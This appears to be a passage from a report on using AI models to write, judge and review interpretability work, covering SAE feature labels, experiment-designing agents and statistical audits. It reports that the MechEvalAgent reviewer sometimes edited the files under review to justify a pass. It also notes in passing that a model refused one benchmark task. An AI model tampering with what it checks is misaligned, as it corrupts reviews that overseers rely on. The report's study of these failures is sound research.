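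Raters also need an "unclassified" category. Haklay and colleagues told Claude to put every component into a group, and GPT-5 had to choose one of the published descriptions. An agent that discovered a new and correct function could therefore be marked right only by accident. EEG readers have long had a category for patterns of uncertain significance, and the 14 and 6 per second waves would have fit better there than as a new form of epilepsy.

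Such a category can end up holding every case that is hard to classify. Schirmann reports that psychiatrists in the 1920s complained that "psychopathic" had become a wastebasket. A comment on each case guards against this, as it does for "other" on the rating form, but only if someone reads the comments regularly.

Finally, teams should reread old cases on a schedule. For an SAE with 16,384 features, a random 2% sample is 328 features, which would take about 27 hours to review at five minutes each. If 5% of the labels in that sample are wrong, the share in the whole catalogue is probably between 3 and 7%. The raters should not see the old labels, and the sample has to be random. If a team rereads only the labels somebody has complained about, it will miss the mistakes that everyone accepts. Rereading only surprising results biases the corrections toward what the team already expects, as happened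 with the observer who recounted every cell that didn't have 48 chromosomes.

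## Using AI models as observers

AI models already write most feature labels. They also increasingly judge the labels, choose experiments and review finished research, so they need to be checked like any other observers.

### Writing and scoring labels

The usual procedure has two steps, writing a label and testing it. Jin and colleagues used it to evaluate their new penalty for SAEs, sampling 128 features from each SAE. For each feature, a model called the explainer reads 15 texts in which the feature is active, with the activating words marked and the text with the strongest activation first. It then writes the label, a sentence of at most 30 words describing what the feature responds to. A second model, the judge, sees only this label and 15 new texts, and predicts which of them activate the feature. A program compares these predictions with the feature's measured activity, and the share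 that are correct is the label's score.

In one example, the marked words include "round", "circular" and "cylindrical", and the label mentions words for round or circular shapes. The new texts include a crater with a circular structure and the "eleventh round" of a sports series. A judge who takes the label literally will leave out the sports series. If the feature responds to "round" in every sense, that prediction is wrong and the label loses a point for being too narrow.

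Each prediction is checked against the feature's measured activity, so a lenient judge can't raise a label's score by saying yes more often. But if most of the new texts are unrelated to the label, "delays" and "changes to a schedule" will score about the same, because both labels rule out texts such as one about mortgage lobbyists. When Jin and colleagues compared five kinds of SAE, the average scores were all between 0.88 and 0.92. High scores also don't show that training produced the feature, since features from random networks can score highly too.

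### Agents that design their own experiments

In this procedure, researchers decide in advance what evidence the models will see, but an agent can request more. The agent built by Haklay and colleagues, for example, made 6,382 tool calls across the whole study. For the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John, it wrote new test sentences. One, "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", tests whether an attention head responds only when somebody gives something. Another mentions the same person twice, to test whether the head tracks a name or the name's position.

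Such tests could expose a label that fits only the original sentences. Other agents have less freedom. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes InterpAgent, in which a coordinating model directs two others. One extracts SAE features, and the other explains them by proposing, testing and refining hypotheses. The coordinator's instructions forbid it to invent new tasks, which makes runs easier to compare but leaves less room to investigate unexpected results.

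*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments in general AI research, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each of eight tasks, and their best attempt on each task became the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. This figure covers only seven tasks because Opus 5.5 refused one.

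The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An interpretability agent that rarely repeats experiments could base its explanation on an ablation effect that disappears on a different set of sentences.

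The tasks also came with a score that the model could use to track its progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the lower figure is unfair to the model because the experts had the score. But interpretability seems closer to the version without a score, because an agent has no number for checking whether its account of a circuit is right.

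*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Anthropic's own test of research judgment, used people's preferences as the standard. Experienced AI safety researchers rated research proposals, and their ratings yielded 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly preferred. Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time (about ±10 points), compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. The human figure was 53% before the researchers discussed their ratings with a partner. After discussion, it was 68% when only ratings given with strong confidence counted, and 77% when the proposal pairs were also limited to those with a rating gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. TasteVal measured results, but nobody knows which of the proposals in *TASTE* would have worked.

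### Three ways of checking an AI judge against people

To check their AI judge, GPT-5-mini, Jin and colleagues had three people repeat the whole procedure for 30 features. Each person wrote their own labels and made 15 predictions per feature, or 450 in total. On average, the people's predictions matched the AI's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the scores was only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three people.

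The match rate measures agreement on single predictions, such as whether the feature will be active in the text about the crater, while the correlation measures whether features that score well with people also score well with the AI. A match rate of 97.3% leaves about 12 disagreements in 450 predictions, and each moves a feature's score by one point out of 15. If nearly all features score between 13 and 15, one point is enough to change their order.

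Suppose the 12 disagreements fall on 12 different features, half of them in each direction. If the features' scores have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the correlation will be about 0.75. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the same disagreements give a correlation of 0.95. The correlation can therefore be modest even if GPT-5-mini reads texts well. This test is weak evidence that the AI can rank features as people would, especially since a correlation of 0.74 from 30 features has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.87. A better test would include many features with poor labels.

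*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checked whether people can use an AI's labels. The paper's model, also called SAEExplainer, writes labels without reading any examples. The researchers insert a feature's direction into the model's own activations, and the model describes it. They first train the model to imitate labels from Neuronpedia. Then it writes six candidate labels for each feature, and another model writes four texts from each candidate. Further training makes SAEExplainer more likely to write labels whose texts activate the feature strongly.

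In the test, three people saw a label and two texts with similar meanings. One text activated the feature strongly and the other not at all, and they had to pick the one that activated it. Each person did this for 50 features, so guessing would give 25 correct answers on average. The table also includes a test without people, on one layer of Gemma 2 9B. A model wrote ten sentences from each label, and a sentence counted if the feature reached at least half of its highest recorded activation.

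| Source of the labels | People's correct choices out of 50 | Sentences that strongly activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default labels | 31.00 | 21% |
| Activation Oracles, a model trained to answer questions about activations | 31.67 | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 37.33 | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.67 | 40% |
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 46% |

The default labels helped people only a little. SAEExplainer's lead over Claude is three features out of 50, which could easily be chance, but its lead over the default labels is too large to be easily explained by chance.

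Writing new sentences from the labels was a harder test, and even the best labels failed it more than half the time. A label can be good enough for choosing between two texts but too vague for writing a new one that activates the feature. For example, Neuronpedia's label for one feature mentioned web development and programming instructions, but a sentence about an HTML template did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer's label named the programming language Dart, and a sentence about Dart activated the feature more strongly than any text on record.

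However, training for strong activation can make labels worse at describing a feature's effect on the output. This happened when SAEExplainer's training chose from ten candidate labels per feature instead of two, even though the final labels produced more activating sentences. The labels may have drifted towards the feature's most extreme examples.

The least demanding check is to ask people whether they find an explanation helpful. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu et al., 2026), AI models proposed 54 hypotheses about how a language model's play changed as it learned the board game Diplomacy, and three developers of the training environment rated them. For hypotheses based on groups of related SAE features, the AI's scores correctly predicted 95% of the time whether the developers would find them helpful. The developers rated hypotheses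 from AI-written summaries of the games highest, calling 90% of them helpful on average.

Yan and colleagues then tested whether a hypothesis helped an AI judge tell an excerpt from early in training from a late one. They report that 26 of 29 hypotheses based on grouped features made a significant difference, but only 3 of 14 from the summaries did. The test put the summaries at a disadvantage, because they often describe long-term strategy and the judge saw only 250 tokens from each game. Even so, the developers' favourite hypotheses were the least useful in this test. Yan and colleagues also conclude from their studies with people that explanations that seem helpful may harm understanding. An AI judge could therefore predict expert ratings perfectly and still pick the wrong explanations.

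### MechEvalAgent, a reviewer that runs the code

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, February 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that reviews whole interpretability projects. The agent runs on Claude Code, a coding agent, and answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Some questions are about coherence, such as whether the conclusions match the results. Others are about reproducibility, including whether the code runs and whether a fresh session can repeat the results from the plan and code without seeing the report. The rest are about whether the findings hold for a new model, new texts or a similar task.

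MechEvalAgent reviewed 30 research outputs. Ten were attempts by an AI agent to replicate known findings, ten were an AI agent's studies of open questions such as how a model recognises sarcasm, and ten were projects by human researchers. Three of the paper's authors reviewed the same outputs with the same checklists, one author per output. They took 2.2 hours per output on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for the AI-written projects and about an hour for the human ones.

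The agent gave the same answer as the human reviewer on more than 80% of the checklist items. People found 87 problems, and the agent found 67 of these plus 51 that people had missed. In one project, the report gave a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for a circuit, but the agent obtained 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, and the report didn't mention this. The agent missed 20 of the problems that people found. In a study of multilingual instructions, for example, a human reviewer noticed that a figure presented as support for a neuron's role came from the translation task alone.

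Most of the agreement came from items that both sides passed. The two sides raised 205 flags in total, counting shared problems twice, and 134 of those flags (65%) matched one from the other side.

The agent agreed with people much more often when it could run the code. When it could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45% on average, and the agent reported too many failures. A reviewer who passed every item would probably have agreed with people more often.

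The evidence for MechEvalAgent has some weaknesses. Only one person reviewed each output, so it is unknown how often two reviewers would have agreed, and 80% could be close to the best possible result or well below it. The reviewers had also helped to build the system. They rated the agent's findings above 4.7 out of 5, but they had read its reasons first, which may have swayed them, as an AI's explanations misled one of the experts who used DECODE.

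In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the files it was reviewing so that it could justify a pass, until Bai and colleagues restricted its access. Its answers also varied between runs. The researchers ran each review three times and counted an item as failed if any run failed it. Agreement with people rose to 89.4% with a majority vote instead of this rule.

### Estimating how many problems both missed

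People and the agent together found 138 different problems, and there were probably others that neither found. The total can be estimated the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Bai and colleagues don't use this method, so the following estimate is this report's own, calculated from their counts.

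The agent found 67 of the 87 problems that people found, or 77%. If it also found 77% of all the problems, its 118 finds imply a total of

87 × 118 / 67 ≈ 153

| | Agent found it | Agent missed it |
|---|---|---|
| People found it | 67 | 20 |
| People missed it | 51 | about 15 (estimated) |

Both would then have missed about 15 problems. Chance alone makes this uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 7 to 32.

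The estimate assumes that every reported problem is real, and some probably aren't. The agent often marked repeated code as redundant when people did not, because they read the checklist differently. Counting a failure in any of three runs also adds false alarms. If 20 of the agent's 51 extra problems were not real, the estimate of problems missed by both the agent and people would fall to about nine. The published counts may also be inconsistent, since averages in the paper's appendix imply that only the agent found about 137 problems, rather than 51.

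The estimate also assumes that people and the agent miss problems independently. This is unlikely, because obvious problems are easier for both to find than subtle ones. Suppose the odds of the agent finding a problem are three times as high if people found it too. The same counts then imply about 46 problems missed by both, and a total of 184. There could even be 50 more problems that neither could ever notice, such as a mistaken assumption shared by the whole field. The three counts would be the same, and the formula would still give 153. So if the reported problems are real, 15 is better read as a minimum for the number of problems missed by both.

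### Errors that AI models share

Adding more AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Models from different companies learn from many of the same papers, including any errors in published accounts of circuits. MechEvalAgent's replication test uses the same model in a fresh session, which stops the model from copying the first report but doesn't change what it learned in training.

Agreement among models can't rule out shared errors. When Jin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the judge, the two models' scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94 for the five kinds of SAE. This suggests the choice between these two judges matters little, but both come from OpenAI and could misread the same labels. The grades that seven AI models gave Joshi and colleagues' claims aren't seven independent judgments either.

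When AI judges make the same mistakes, they agree more often, which can make a less accurate panel look more reliable. Suppose five judges are each wrong about 20% of labels, and a majority vote decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time, and any two judges agree on 68% of labels. If instead all five judges mislabel the same 15% of items and their remaining errors are independent, each judge is still wrong 20% of the time, but the majority is wrong about 15% of the time, and any two judges agree on 91% of labels.

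Using judge models from several companies may reduce the problem, but a different kind of evidence is better. MechEvalAgent's results improved when it could run the code, and SAEExplainer measured what activated each feature to correct labels it had learned from Neuronpedia. Planted circuits, such as those in AgenticInterpBench, provide answers that don't come from earlier interpretations.

### What people should still do

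People should choose the anchor examples, because these examples determine what the AI's grades mean. The anchors should include poor labels and cases with no pattern. A team should put some anchors in the AI judge's instructions and hide others in every batch. When a company updates its model, the team can use the hidden anchors to check whether the new version grades more strictly or more leniently.

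People should also decide the borderline cases. Bai and colleagues suggest looking more closely at items on which repeated runs disagree, and a team can do the same when different models disagree or a score is close to the pass mark. For experiments, the team can require the agent to repeat a surprising result with new texts before drawing a conclusion, as the strongest experts in TasteVal did with random seeds. The team can then use people's decisions and reasons as new anchor examples.

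Errors that all the models share don't show up as borderline cases, so people also need to audit a random sample, including labels that every AI judge accepted. As with any explanation, they should form their own interpretation before reading the label.

Such an audit can also correct the AI's totals. Suppose an AI judge accepts 12,000 of the 16,384 labels in an SAE, or 73%. People review 200 random accepted labels and find that 170 (85%) are good. They also review 100 random rejected labels, of which 20 (20%) turn out to be good. The estimated number of good labels is

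12,000 × 0.85 + 4,384 × 0.20 ≈ 11,077

or 68% of the total, with a margin of about ±4 points. At five minutes per label, the audit takes 25 hours. The team should repeat it whenever it changes the judge, the instructions or the kind of feature, because the 85% and 20% may no longer hold.
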